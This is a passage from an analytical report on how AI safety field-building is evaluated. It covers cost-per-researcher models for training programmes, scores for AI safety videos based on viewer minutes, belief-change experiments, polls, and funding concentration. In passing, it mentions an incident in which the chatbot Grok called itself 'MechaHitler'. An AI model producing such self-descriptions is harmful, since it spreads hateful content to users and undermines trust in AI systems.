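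In the modellers' own tests, moderately changing wages, fixed costs or graduates' job prospects usually changed the student results by less than a factor of three. But switching between two plausible views of how relevant different research is could change them by a factor of 1,000. The student group ranks first among the student programmes at very high discount rates and joint last at very low ones.

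They say they want the models to "support — not determine" decisions. They intended the models to help CAIS see which assumptions its plans depend on and to help organisations that disagree find out why, and they invited critics to publish models of their own. The models are good for this. A funder who thinks engineers matter more can change the 0.1 and see which programmes move up. But ranking grants by the final column would be a mistake.

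A QARY measures only technical research, so any grant for policy work would score zero. Nearly half of the field's full-time workers in 2025 were doing work other than technical research.

### Pricing a researcher at AI Safety Camp

Holton and Yagudin's assessment of AI Safety Camp, published in January 2024, starts from participants' actual careers. From an online search, they estimated that 7.9% of participants plausibly became safety researchers because of the camp, and they used a range of 5% to 10% for the cost estimate. They assumed 100 participants a year, since the camp had grown from 32 to 130, and used the organisers' proposed budgets of $60,000 to $300,000.

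| Annual budget | Cost per new researcher at 10% | Cost per new researcher at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $6,000 | $12,000 |
| $300,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 |

The camp's organisers quoted a range of $12,000 to $30,000, which leaves out both the best and worst cases. Their worst case is $60,000, but the cost could be higher still. At 1.6%, the lowest rate consistent with the camp's survey, the larger budget works out to about $190,000 per researcher. These estimates also combine budgets for future camps with results from past ones, which were online and may have attracted different people.

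Someone labeled a "new researcher" might have become one without the camp. The assessment acknowledges that the camp draws on people already interested in AI safety, and that some who seemed to change course might have done so anyway.

A former participant, commenting on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, thought the camp had less impact than MATS but cost about 50 times less. Another commenter asked whether this meant that MATS spends up to $1.5 million on each new researcher. The 50-fold difference almost certainly referred to the cost per participant, which was $600 to $3,000 at the camp and, by one guess, around $50,000 at MATS. If half of MATS's fellows were new researchers who needed the programme, each would cost $100,000, about three times the camp's $30,000 per new researcher. MATS could easily justify the higher cost if its researchers were better or started sooner.

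When a reader mentioned the CAIS models, Holton made a quick conversion. If a new researcher does ten quality-adjusted years of work and costs $30,000, then

10 ÷ $30,000 = 333 QARYs per $1 million.

This is close to the figure for undergraduate stipends (340). Holton thought it was close to the CAIS estimate for MLSS, which was 19.

A commenter objected that 333 was far too high by CAIS's rules, which count an engineer as a tenth of a scientist and apply a 20% discount rate, so that even an endless career adds up to only five years. Holton accepted this. He discounted ten years of work to about 4.5 and counted only half of the new researchers, assuming the rest would be engineers, which lowered the estimate to about 75. He added that a three-year delay before people started would halve it again. Together, these changes cut the estimate by a factor of almost nine without any new information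 about the camp.

### Counterfactual share and timelines

Neither version allows for people who would have become researchers without the camp, or for the possibility that AI systems will overtake human researchers before ten years are up. Suppose a fraction *c* of the new researchers would never have entered the field otherwise, and each does *L* years of useful work before AI overtakes them. Leaving out the discount, and keeping Holton's $30,000, the camp produces

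1,000,000 × *c* × *L* ÷ 30,000

QARYs per $1 million.

| Share who needed the camp | 10 years | 5 years | 3 years | 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 333 | 167 | 100 | 33 |
| 50% | 167 | 83 | 50 | 17 |
| 20% | 67 | 33 | 20 | 7 |
| 10% | 33 | 17 | 10 | 3 |

The top left corner is Holton's first answer, and the bottom right is 100 times smaller. 80,000 Hours assumed a 10% effect for BlueDot's courses, and Kidd expects human-level AI within a few years. Combining these two views would give about 10 QARYs per $1 million, a thirtieth of Holton's figure. If the cost per researcher also varied from $6,000 to $60,000, the highest estimate would be 1,000 times the lowest.

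The table understates cost-effectiveness in one way, because it gives no credit for helping people start sooner. Suppose only 10% of the researchers needed the camp, AI overtakes them in three years, and the camp gets the other 90% started six months sooner. The new careers add 0.3 years per researcher and the acceleration adds 0.45, so the total rises from 10 to 25 QARYs per $1 million. When time is short, acceleration can easily be worth more than new careers. That supports MATS's choice to make acceleration its main goal, provided that participants do start sooner.

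Assuming that people's work becomes worthless the day AI overtakes them may also be too harsh. Experienced researchers might still be needed to direct AI agents and check their results. But newcomers who take a year to become productive have only two useful years out of three.

Adding the 20% discount makes the answer less sensitive to timelines. Ten years of work counts as 4.5 and three years as 2.4, so cutting the period from ten years to three removes a bit under half of the value instead of 70%. Applying both adjustments could double count, since anyone who picked a high discount rate because they expect powerful AI soon has already allowed for some of the years that the table removes.

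Short timelines would also widen the gap between CAIS's student and professional programmes. At a discount rate of 20% a year, someone who starts safety research today does nearly half of their discounted lifetime work in the first three years, while a high school student who will start research in eight years does none in that time. If AI had been certain to overtake human researchers by the summer of 2026, most of the value that CAIS estimated for Atlas in 2023 would have been lost, while the workshop would have kept perhaps half of its value.

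### What funders have published since

More recent claims about cost-effectiveness include fewer calculations. In 2025, Hazell called talent programmes' cost-effectiveness "often excellent", mainly because three months of a fellow's salary is cheap compared with a changed career, but he gave no figure for how many careers change. Asya, in *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, gave no calculation to support the belief that Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team had been several times, and "maybe an order of magnitude", more impactful than its technical grantmaking. However, ML4Good has published a full cost per outcome, and a separate model values AI safety videos by weighting the minutes people watch.

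The CAIS models leave out the possibility that a programme does more harm than good. They value a year spent on an irrelevant topic at zero QARYs, and none of the weights that CAIS reports is negative. In a comment on Hazell's post, Holly Elmore wrote that recruiting for Anthropic is bad, so the return on some programmes might be negative. Michael Dickens replied that about 80% of MATS alumni were working on safety and 10% on capabilities, and guessed that the overall effect was still positive. On those figures, the capabilities researchers would cancel an eighth of the benefit if each did as much harm as one safety researcher did good, and all of it if each did eight times as much harm.

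The boldest recent figure comes from Coefficient Giving's 2026 call for career programmes. Coefficient Giving expects each dollar granted to create about $5,500 of social benefit. It based this on estimates for about 85% of the money and describes the numbers as "early and uncertain". Many of the grantees work on causes other than AI. For the most common type of grant, Coefficient Giving compared the expected career changes per dollar with a minimum standard, which it calls its bar. The bar is presumably lower than the $5,500, which is an average across the grants.

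Nobody appears to have published a bar in QARYs. For AI Safety Camp to match $5,500 per dollar, each QARY would have to be worth about $16.5 million to society on Holton's first conversion, and about $73 million on his second. Either value could be right, but only if a year of good research makes a catastrophe at least slightly less likely. The CAIS modellers chose not to estimate that effect. They wrote that measuring programmes by the reduction in existential risk would make very different projects comparable, but would require strong assumptions about how research years improve safety.

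## Evidence on communication with the public

A QARY measures only technical research, so a video that persuaded a million voters to worry about AI would score zero unless some of them became researchers. The career surveys found that videos and essays do bring people into the field, but many communicators also want to change what the public thinks and what politicians hear, and measuring that requires a different unit.

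In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen (2025) proposed a measure called the quality-adjusted viewer minute (QAVM). Both have a stake in the subject. Abramovitch makes grants through Manifund, and Chen writes in the introduction to the newsletter version that AI safety videos are among the most popular projects Manifund funds and that it may fund more of them.

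### How the video comparison worked

A video's score is

QAVM = views × length × share watched × *Qa* × *Qf* × *Qm*

The first three terms give the total minutes people spent watching. The others are weights:

- *Qa* is the quality of the audience. A person picked at random from the whole world counts as 1, and someone with more influence, money or relevant talent counts for more.
- *Qf* is the fidelity of the message, meaning how well the video gets something important across. The standard is the average video by Robert Miles, who has explained AI safety on YouTube for about ten years. If you would swap five minutes of another video for one minute of Miles, that video scores 0.2.
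- *Qm* is how closely the message matches what the evaluator wants people to hear. It runs from 1 down to −1, for a video that argues the exact opposite.

Abramovitch used a script to collect views and video lengths from YouTube, and assumed that people watched 33% of each video unless the creator sent better figures. Abramovitch counted the creators' unpaid time as a cost, at a market rate, and subtracted any revenue from the total. Subtracting revenue can greatly raise the scores of channels that earn money. The podcast Cognitive Revolution cost about $750,000 and brought in $500,000, so its score is three times what it would be on the full cost. A channel that broke even would have an infinite score, and Abramovitch conceded that the formula doesn't handle such cases well.

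Views times length for Miles's videos came to about 96 million minutes, and a third of that is roughly 31.6 million. Miles's audience got a weight of 12 and the other two weights were 1, which makes 379 million QAVMs. Abramovitch put the cost at $1 million, so the channel produced 379 QAVMs per dollar, more than the 150 to 300 that Abramovitch and Chen gave as typical of good channels. If Miles's audience had a weight of 4, as the audience of the animated channel Rational Animations did, the score would be 126, below that range.

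The 12 came partly from asking about 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched. Everyone named Miles first, and three said they worked in AI safety because of the videos. Abramovitch had met most of these people at Mox, a shared workspace in San Francisco, or at a local social event, and accepted that this biased the sample. The answers are decent evidence that Miles is well known in that community, but they don't show that Miles's average viewer is worth three times as much as Rational Animations' average viewer.

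### The ranking and its errors

The channels AI Species and Cognitive Revolution, which both earn money from their content, came out near the top, along with well-produced videos of 5 to 30 minutes. Rational Animations came eighth, mainly because it had spent $4.4 million, more than all the others combined. For comparison, Abramovitch estimated that a Super Bowl advert would buy 24 QAVMs per dollar. (That gives American viewers a weight of 3. Abramovitch later suggested that average incomes could justify 7, which would raise the advert to 56.)

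Michael Dickens re-ranked the channels by views per dollar and by several combinations of views and minutes. The minutes in this table are approximate because they were calculated from those combinations. Neither column includes the quality weights or later corrections.

| Channel | Views per dollar | Viewer minutes per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Michaël Trazzi (TikTok) | 217 | 20 |
| AI in Context | 36 | 360 |
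| AI Species | 35 | 350 |
| Future of Life Institute podcast | 35 | 170 |
| Cognitive Revolution | 23 | 240 |
| The AI Risk Network | 8 | 140 |
| Robert Miles | 7 | 30 |
| The Inside View | 7 | 60 |
| Rational Animations | 5 | 30 |
| Doom Debates | 1 | 20 |

Trazzi's TikTok clips are far ahead on views but tied for last on minutes, so the choice between these two measures matters more here than any of the weights.

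Some of the data were also badly wrong. Trazzi reported over 4 million minutes of watch time on TikTok, which raises the clips from 18 to 160 minutes per dollar, even using Abramovitch's cost estimate. The Future of Life Institute's figure covered its whole YouTube channel, including popular short films about killer robots and nuclear war, although the podcast accounted for about 1 million of the channel's 17 million views. Miles thought the comparison had understated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of 12 to 15, because it left out his appearances on the channel Computerphile and he had received only about $300,000 in grants. Chen replied that the $1 million cost estimate was meant to include the value of Miles's unpaid time.

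Even with corrected data, the ranking depends on how the clips are weighted. Abramovitch gave Trazzi's TikTok clips an overall weight of 0.1, while Trazzi gave them 1 after halving a higher estimate. On the corrected minutes, the clips score 16 QAVMs per dollar with Abramovitch's weight, which is worse than the Super Bowl advert, and 160 with Trazzi's, which is as good as a good YouTube channel.

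Chen was more confident in the relative rankings than in what a QAVM is worth, and both evaluators encouraged readers to put in their own weights. They deserve credit for publishing a spreadsheet so that creators could find the mistakes, which nobody can do with a funder's private evaluation. But Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* already uses the results to promote a new programme, offering 20 creators three paid months and citing an average of about 120 viewer minutes per dollar. That average comes from channels that survived. It excludes new creators who gave up after six videos, and some of the 20 fellows will presumably give up too.

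### Watching and acting

Martin Percy, who makes interactive training videos, raised a more basic objection. Percy argued that YouTube exists to sell advertising, so it measures exposure and collects no data on whether viewers understood a video, changed their minds or did anything afterwards. Another commenter compared measuring QAVMs to counting the bednets a charity hands out instead of the malaria cases it prevents.

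Percy suggests putting questions inside the video. In Percy's workshops, the share of participants who thought the AI revolution would matter as much as human evolution rose from about 10% at the start to 40% at the end. Comparing these answers measures belief, but only minutes later and with no comparison group. A commenter called lucia suggested tracking the steps between watching and impact, using measures such as shares, surveys after viewing, and clicks through to careers advice.

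Trazzi's *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (2025) proposes measuring videos by the actions viewers take instead of the minutes they watch. Its example is a video by the YouTuber Siliconversations that urged viewers to email their political representatives using a tool from the campaign group ControlAI. The video led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one email for every 40 views. Rational Animations made a video with ControlAI that got 1.4 million views but, as far as Trazzi could learn, led to far fewer emails.

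The Rational Animations video would almost certainly rank higher on minutes watched, so minutes watched and emails sent give opposite rankings. Emails are the better measure if the aim is to put pressure on politicians. But a click-through tool makes emails easy to send, and representatives may learn to ignore them. Trazzi also accepts that counting actions is short-sighted, because a video can be the first step in a career change that takes years.

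Trazzi's final formula keeps the three weights and adds two more, for how neglected and how original the content is. If each of the five weights could be three times too high or too low, the total could be wrong by a factor of 243 in either direction.

Abramovitch agreed that viewing minutes are a proxy for what a funder really wants, such as thought, career changes, protests or letters to the government. He argued that longer viewing is still a reasonable sign of engagement, because people rarely act on a one-minute clip. Dickens suspected that the hundredth minute matters far less than the first.

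The two sides were closer than they sounded on one example. A critic preferred 100 million people watching for two minutes to 4 million watching for an hour. Abramovitch thought he might agree, but would prefer the hour-long video if 5 or 6 million people watched it. That implies a minute of the long video is worth between 55% and 85% of a minute of the short one. Advertising prices suggest that the value of a minute falls more steeply as videos get longer. Drew Spartz, who runs AI Species, earned about $7 per thousand views on a 40-minute video and $4 on a 10-minute one, so four times the length brought in less than twice the money. Spartz still avoids very short videos, because their makers are known for having little influence over what viewers do.

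### AI in Context

80,000 Hours launched its own channel, AI in Context, in 2025, and its *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* gives much fuller data than the comparison had. The first video dramatises AI 2027, a scenario in which AI advances very quickly, and the second is about an incident in which the chatbot Grok called itself MechaHitler. The last two rows of the table use the retrospective's own estimates of what an hour of viewing is worth.

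| | AI 2027 video | MechaHitler video |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Average share watched | 29% | 35% |
| Cost, including staff time | about $160,000 | about $174,000 |
| Cost per hour watched | $0.11 | $0.39 |
| Cost per equivalent reading hour, at 1/3 | $0.33 | $1.17 |
| Cost per equivalent reading hour, at 1/300 | $33 | $117 |

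80,000 Hours thinks an hour spent watching its videos is worth between 1/300 and 1/3 as much as an hour spent reading its website. Viewers pay less attention than readers and are less likely to be the people it wants to reach, although fewer of them would have found 80,000 Hours without the videos.

A commenter on the organisation's 2025 review divided its total costs by the hours people spent with its content and got about $18 an hour for 2024, which can serve as a rough benchmark for this hundredfold range. If a viewing hour is worth 1/3 of a reading hour, the AI 2027 video cost less than a fiftieth of the benchmark. At 1/300, it cost nearly twice the benchmark, and the MechaHitler video cost more than six times the benchmark. The AI 2027 video beats the benchmark if a viewing hour is worth more than about 1/160 of a reading hour, and the MechaHitler video does if it is worth more than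 1/46. Both thresholds lie inside the range, so the estimate can't show whether either video was better value than the organisation's average work.

80,000 Hours is more optimistic, saying that even at 1/300, the cost is towards the low end for programmes it considers worthwhile. That may be right, since the benchmark mixes very different activities and an hour of individual advice presumably costs far more than an hour on a website. But seeing the costs of those other programmes would help.

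When a reader asked what the videos were for, a member of the video team replied that they had not yet settled on a final measure, "so we don't know how much impact we're having". The team wanted to work one out within the next quarter or two. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* for late 2025 reported that the second video had passed three million views and that the video team had doubled to four people. Expanding a channel with two popular videos was a reasonable bet, but the evidence for it showed only that the videos reached many people.

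80,000 Hours (2025) reports that its marketing team reduced spending on online adverts and YouTube sponsorships after an internal analysis of their impact.

### Experiments on changing beliefs

Several researchers have tested whether messages about AI risk change what people believe. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, has the strongest design. It reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing.

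The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in one experiment and 0.25 in another. On a ten-point scale, the increase was 0.31 and not significant after correcting for the number of tests. These effects are small, but participants only read headlines. People were more worried about present harms throughout, and the headlines did not consistently reduce that concern. Hoes and Gilardi report no follow-up, so how long the effect lasted is unknown.

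A weaker study found a bigger change after a longer treatment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed people before and after a talk and discussion at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad if companies went largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Afterwards, 29 gave a higher answer, six gave a lower one, and 54 gave the same one.

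Soares gave the talk and co-authored the study. The study had no control group, and about half of the 180 attendees are missing from the matched sample. People who have just heard an hour of argument for one answer may also feel some pressure to give it, even anonymously. The audience was unusual too, since 93% already agreed that AI extinction risk should be a global priority.

Audience members who had heard only a little about the subject moved up by 12 points, while those who had heard a great deal moved up by 3. None of the ten self-described experts moved up, and two moved down. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) gave AI experts short readings on safety and found only a slight trend towards more concern, which could have been due to chance. Communicators who want to persuade AI researchers probably shouldn't rely on results from the general public.

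Other tests have found larger effects using looser measures. In a pilot study, Noah Wilson had participants read a three-minute explainer on superintelligence, and 52% then said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks. Asking people whether an article changed their minds encourages them to say yes, so measuring their concern before and after reading would have been more reliable.

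The Existential Risk Observatory's *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* used surveys to test news articles and videos on the American and Dutch public. The group's founder later gave an average "persistent conversion rate" of 22%, the share of people who came to see AI as an existential risk and still did later. This is one of the few attempts to measure persistence. The founder also estimated that the group's media work had converted 1.8 million people, which at 22% implies an audience of about 8 million. That audience estimate is based mostly on newspaper circulation figures, which the founder admits may be too high. Many people who buy a newspaper never read a given article, so a rate measured among survey participants who were asked to read it may not apply to them.

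Campaigners also test messages to decide which to use. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested theirs on 1,063 people and argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting mobilisation. The Centre for Future Generations' summary, *AI risk communication for public mobilization*, singles out risks to jobs and children instead. In Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), focus groups of conservatives and liberals reacted to messages as they heard them. The story that worked with every group began with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved on to OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, and ended with future catastrophes. Such tests help campaigners choose a script, but a favourable reaction in a focus group does not show a lasting change of mind.

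80,000 Hours could run a better test of the AI 2027 video by paying half of a survey panel to watch it and the other half to watch something unrelated, then questioning everyone a month later. Detecting a rise in concern from 60% to 65% would take about 1,470 people in each group. At $10 per person, the test would cost about $29,000, less than a fifth of what the video cost to make. It would overstate the effect on people who stop watching after ten minutes, but it would narrow the range between 1/3 and 1/300.

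### What the polls can show

Americans are worried about AI. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) found that 64% of US adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8% thought development was too slow. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026) found that negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys it compared. It also cites a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

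Much of the public's concern about AI came before the recent videos, so the field's communicators can't credit their videos for all of it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites 2023 polls in which 61% of Americans said AI posed risks to humanity and 43% were at least somewhat concerned that it would cause human extinction.

The rise from 43% to 73% over three years may not reflect a change in opinion, because the pollsters and questions differ, and "threaten human survival" is a weaker claim than "cause extinction". Results vary even when the wording is identical. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* found that 59% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. For the same statement, a July 2023 YouGov poll of voters found 70% agreement, and a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates found about 40%,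 as Kestin and Soares note. To measure a trend, a pollster has to ask similar samples the same question every year.

Even a clear trend in public opinion wouldn't show what caused it. Over the same years, people started using chatbots at work, read about layoffs and data centres, and heard company executives warn about their own products. The Hugging Face breach probably frightened more people than any explainer about AI safety did.

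A single video could directly change national opinion only slightly. If all 8.9 million views of the AI 2027 video came from different people among the roughly 270 million American adults, and 22% of them changed their minds, national opinion would move by 0.7 percentage points, much less than the margin of error in an ordinary poll. This is a rough upper limit because many viewers live elsewhere and some were already worried.

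Communicators could still have had a large indirect effect. The 2023 open letter calling for a pause and CAIS's one-sentence statement on extinction got wide news coverage, and a journalist or senator who watches one video may influence thousands of other people. National polls can't separate these effects from other influences on public opinion. Comparing polls from regions where a campaign ran with polls from similar regions where it didn't would isolate them better, especially if the campaign chose the regions at random.

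### Judging the advocate instead

Evaluators of political advocacy have faced these problems for decades. In *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (2011), Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt argued that funders should judge advocates over time rather than judge single campaigns. Political results depend on opponents, allies and events, which can make a poor campaign succeed or a good one fail for years. Opponents also adapt, so a tactic that worked once may stop working. On this view, funders should look for advocates who read political situations well and change tactics when needed, and should ask others working on the same issues what they think of these advocates.

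Judging channels by repeated success suits AI safety communication better than ranking videos by quality-adjusted viewer minutes (QAVMs). Siliconversations' 2,000 emails came from one video, and the next could flop. AI in Context has passed a million views twice, with videos on quite different subjects, which is better evidence of skill.

The objection is that skill is no easier to observe than impact. If 100 advocates each ran three campaigns with an even chance of success, about 12 or 13 would win all three by luck alone and look skilled. Reputation doesn't solve this, because it depends partly on the same results and partly on personal connections. Abramovitch's audience weight for Miles was in effect a reputation score from one small group in San Francisco. Skill at attracting viewers may also have little to do with skill at changing their minds, and the videos' track record covers only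 the first.

Judging the team in advance would have been hard too. 80,000 Hours expected its first video to get between 15,000 and 50,000 views, but the video got at least 178 times as many. A funder who had relied on that forecast could easily have turned the team down.

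## Evidence on coordination, funding and independence

Coordination, in Slattery's framework, is how well organisations fit their work together. An evaluation of a single programme would miss its effects. For example, a funder that turns down a good video team does little lasting harm if another funder backs the team. But if two funders unknowingly pay rival teams to make the same video, they waste money, however good each team is.

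### What coordination should produce

In a well-coordinated field, teams rarely repeat one another's work by accident, and somebody takes on the jobs others have neglected. Groups share tools, and people hear important news in time to act on it.

Much coordination leaves no trace. Suppose two research groups each plan to spend six months building a test for the same dangerous ability. Their leaders happen to meet at a workshop, and one group drops its plan, saving six months of work. No database lists the dropped project, but if the leaders hadn't met, an auditor could have found two similar papers. Counting duplicates therefore detects only failures to coordinate, and some duplication is useful because a second team can catch the first team's mistakes.

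An auditor could still record some signs of success:

| Result | What to record | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Less duplicated work | How many people changed a plan in the past year after learning of someone else's | People forget, and some of the dropped projects would have been better |
| Gaps filled | How many projects on funders' wish lists somebody has started a year later | Funders may want the wrong projects |
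| Shared tools | How many outside groups use each tool | A popular tool can spread its faults |
| Timely information | How long a finding takes to reach the people who need it | Private conversations leave no date |

Wish lists are probably the most practical of these, because they record a gap before anyone fills it. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, Coefficient Giving published one in September 2026 with Project Tailwind, its call for people to found new AI safety organisations. BlueDot has a similar list, although its first ten projects are all about biosecurity.

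Some coordination among funders is already visible. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving handed over its grants for career changers to BlueDot. Lightcone Commons, a new platform where several donors fund projects together, imports applications already submitted elsewhere. Kairos's Talent Commons could do something similar for job candidates. Repeat fellowships are a less clear sign of coordination, since Clay and Kidd disagreed about whether they are wasteful.

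### Two frameworks for assessing a field

The Systemic Design Framework for AI Safety Field-Building (SyDFAIS), from January 2025, starts from a list of what is wrong with the field as a whole:

- People disagree about basic assumptions and about what "safety" and "alignment" mean.
- Different approaches, such as technical work and governance, are separate from one another.
- The field has no shared agenda or strategy.
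- Its infrastructure is scattered, so organisations duplicate effort.
- Its money comes from few sources, and the public knows little about it.

The framework proposes seven steps and uses BlueDot as an example of an organisation that might carry them out. BlueDot would map the field, listen to how its members deal with one another, work out why they behave as they do, and describe a better future. It would then look for useful changes, plan them, and spread the ones that worked. The first step draws on a map of 247 organisations and other actors in ten categories. In the third, BlueDot would look for feedback loops, such as organisations with strong research attracting more money, which lets them do more research and gain more influence.

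The five failings are plausible, but the framework doesn't measure any of them. It began as a project for a BlueDot course and took about 20 hours. Its author found no analysis of how well systemic design works across fields, and acknowledged that the framework lacks clear measures of success.

The other framework has a longer record. The consultancy Bridgespan developed *The Strong Field Framework* (2009) for the James Irvine Foundation, which wanted to spread high school education that prepares students for both college and a career. Bridgespan interviewed more than 60 people, including prominent sceptics, and set up a committee of 24 to advise on the findings. It found that people agreed on the main goals but not on definitions, and that few of them considered this kind of education their main field.

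Other foundations have since used the framework. A health foundation told GEO, a network of grantmakers, that it used a version to identify fields it could usefully support.

Nobody appears to have carried out such an assessment of AI safety. The right-hand column below is a rough attempt based only on published evidence, whereas Bridgespan would also use interviews.

| Component | What Bridgespan asks | AI safety in late 2026 |
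|---|---|---|
| Shared identity | Do people see themselves as one field with a common goal? | Many want to prevent catastrophe, but definitions of safety research vary widely |
| Standards of practice | Do people agree on good practice, train newcomers in it and check quality? | Plenty of training, but no agreed standard for reporting its results |
| Knowledge base | Is there credible evidence that the practices work? | Thousands of papers, but no published comparison group for any of the 17 audited programmes |
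| Leadership and grassroots support | Are there influential leaders and broad support? | Well-known leaders and a worried public, though worry about AI isn't support for the field |
| Funding and supporting policy | Is there enough money, and do public policies help? | Fast-growing funding, with more than half expected from one funder in 2026 |

A proper version would be cheap. Bridgespan suggests 10 to 15 interviews for a quick assessment and 25 to 50 for a thorough one.

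The framework has two weaknesses for this purpose. First, Bridgespan advises assessors to define a field as narrowly as possible, partly so that its members will agree more. An assessor could therefore raise AI safety's score for shared identity by leaving out the people who disagree. Second, Bridgespan defines a field partly by its common approaches. That suits education, where good evidence supports some methods, but in AI safety nobody knows which approach will work, so wide agreement on one could be a bad sign.

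Bridgespan now uses six characteristics, one of which is infrastructure that serves as a field's "connective tissue". Bridgespan (2026) also argues that field-building can be measured rigorously. One of its examples is an evaluation of a foundation's work on early maths, which examined what changed in the field between 2011 and 2023 and how the foundation's money contributed.

### Who writes papers with whom?

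Roytburg and Miller directly measured one boundary, between AI safety and AI ethics, which studies harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to remove irrelevant papers, which left 6,442. They scored each paper by the share of its matching terms that came from the safety list, and each author by their papers' scores. They then linked authors who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper.

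Among the remaining 4,564 authors, 16.9% of links joined people on opposite sides. Judging by the percentages for each side, about half of the links would have done so if authors had paired up at random.

The method produces part of that gap. An author's label comes from their papers, and co-authors share at least one paper, so their labels tend to match. Someone who has written only about safety can't be linked to someone who has written only about ethics, because their joint paper would count towards both records. Every link across the divide therefore involves someone with a mixed record. These people make up 51% of the authors in the network, which suggests a less divided literature than the 83.1% figure does.

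Roytburg and Miller also warn that the connection between the two sides depends on a few people. The best-connected 5% of authors account for 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors. But the figure was still 86.4% when the researchers shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so the divide explains almost none of this concentration. The share of safety–ethics pairs within five steps of each other is a better measure of separation. It was 16.9% (by coincidence, the same as the share of links that cross), compared with 21.5% for shuffled labels, which is a real but modest gap.

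Some separation is natural because ethics and safety researchers study different things. In Silva's data, 78% of ethics papers mention harms that affect society directly, compared with 11% of safety papers. Most of the papers that Roytburg and Miller count as safety fall outside Silva's narrower definition, so the divide may be partly between ethics and ordinary reliability research.

Even so, the two sides overlap. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers and found shared concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. They describe four ways of handling the tension: attacking the other side, avoiding the subject, coexisting politely, and working on shared problems while being open about disagreements. They warn that polite coexistence can lead one side to rediscover the other's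 ideas without citing them. An auditor could measure this duplication by pairing ethics and safety papers on the same problem and checking whether the later paper in each pair cites the earlier one.

Co-authorship is a poor measure of coordination between groups such as researchers and policy staff, who may talk every week without writing anything together. Surveys could record these contacts. AEA365, a blog for evaluators, describes a five-year evaluation of another field-building project that combined repeated surveys of people's networks with five rounds of interviews. Evaluators could do something similar in AI safety by asking people each year whom they would call about an important finding.

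### Close ties and uniform thinking

If such a survey found that everyone in AI safety talks to everyone else, that could be good or bad. Suppose ten teams can choose among five approaches, exactly one of which will work. The most promising approach has a 40% chance of being the right one, and each of the others has a 15% chance. Any team working on the right approach will find the answer.

If the teams persuade one another to work on the favourite approach, the field has a 40% chance of success. If they agree to put two teams on each approach, success is certain. But if the right approach needs at least five teams, putting two on each guarantees failure. The best plan in that case is to put five teams on the favourite and five on one other approach, which gives a 55% chance. Ten teams would be unlikely to arrive at that split without talking to each other.

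A map of who knows whom could look the same in all these cases. To tell them apart, an auditor would need to check whether closely connected groups work on different things and whether they criticise one another in public. Silva found that three topics account for 72% of safety papers, which is a reason to make these checks, though the topics are broad enough to contain many approaches.

Organisations that never meet can also think alike if they all depend on the same funder. In *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, Lewars (2026) recalls strategy meetings in which organisations asked, "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" Lewars, who advises donors and manages a fund, acknowledges a conflict of interest in arguing that donors should spread their money more widely.

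### How concentrated is the money?

The November 2026 edition of the funder bulletin covers 13 funders.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Share | Expected in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | 72% | $1 billion | 54% |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | 0% | $250 million | 13% |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | 11% | $200 million | 11% |
| The other ten | $97 million | 17% | $402 million | 22% |

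One measure of concentration is 1 divided by the sum of the funders' squared shares. Thirteen equal funders would score 13. The actual funders score about 1.9 for 2025 and 3.0 for 2026, so this year's money is about as concentrated as if three funders had given equal amounts.

Coefficient Giving's share is falling because other funders expect to grow faster, not because it is giving less. Its commitments to technical safety, security and field-building rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

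The shares are rough estimates. Besides the double counting, the $1 billion covers all catastrophic risks, including biosecurity, so the true 2026 share for AI safety is probably lower than 54%. The 2025 figure could be too low because it comes from a public database that omits some grants.

Counting funding organisations also overstates how independent the money is. Dustin Moskovitz, one of Coefficient Giving's two main donors, is providing $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended in its main 2026 round. An organisation that lost its Coefficient Giving grant and applied to SFF would be applying to a fund that gets nearly half its money from the same person.

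The OpenAI Foundation would add variety to the field's funding, but it owns about a quarter of OpenAI, which safety groups investigate. By 1 November it had not published a list of its grants in this area, which it calls AI resilience. Some funders take precautions against conflicts of interest. The Astralis Foundation refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. When Coefficient Giving invests in AI companies, it donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation by default, so that its policy grants can't affect the value of its own holdings.

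### If the largest funder stopped

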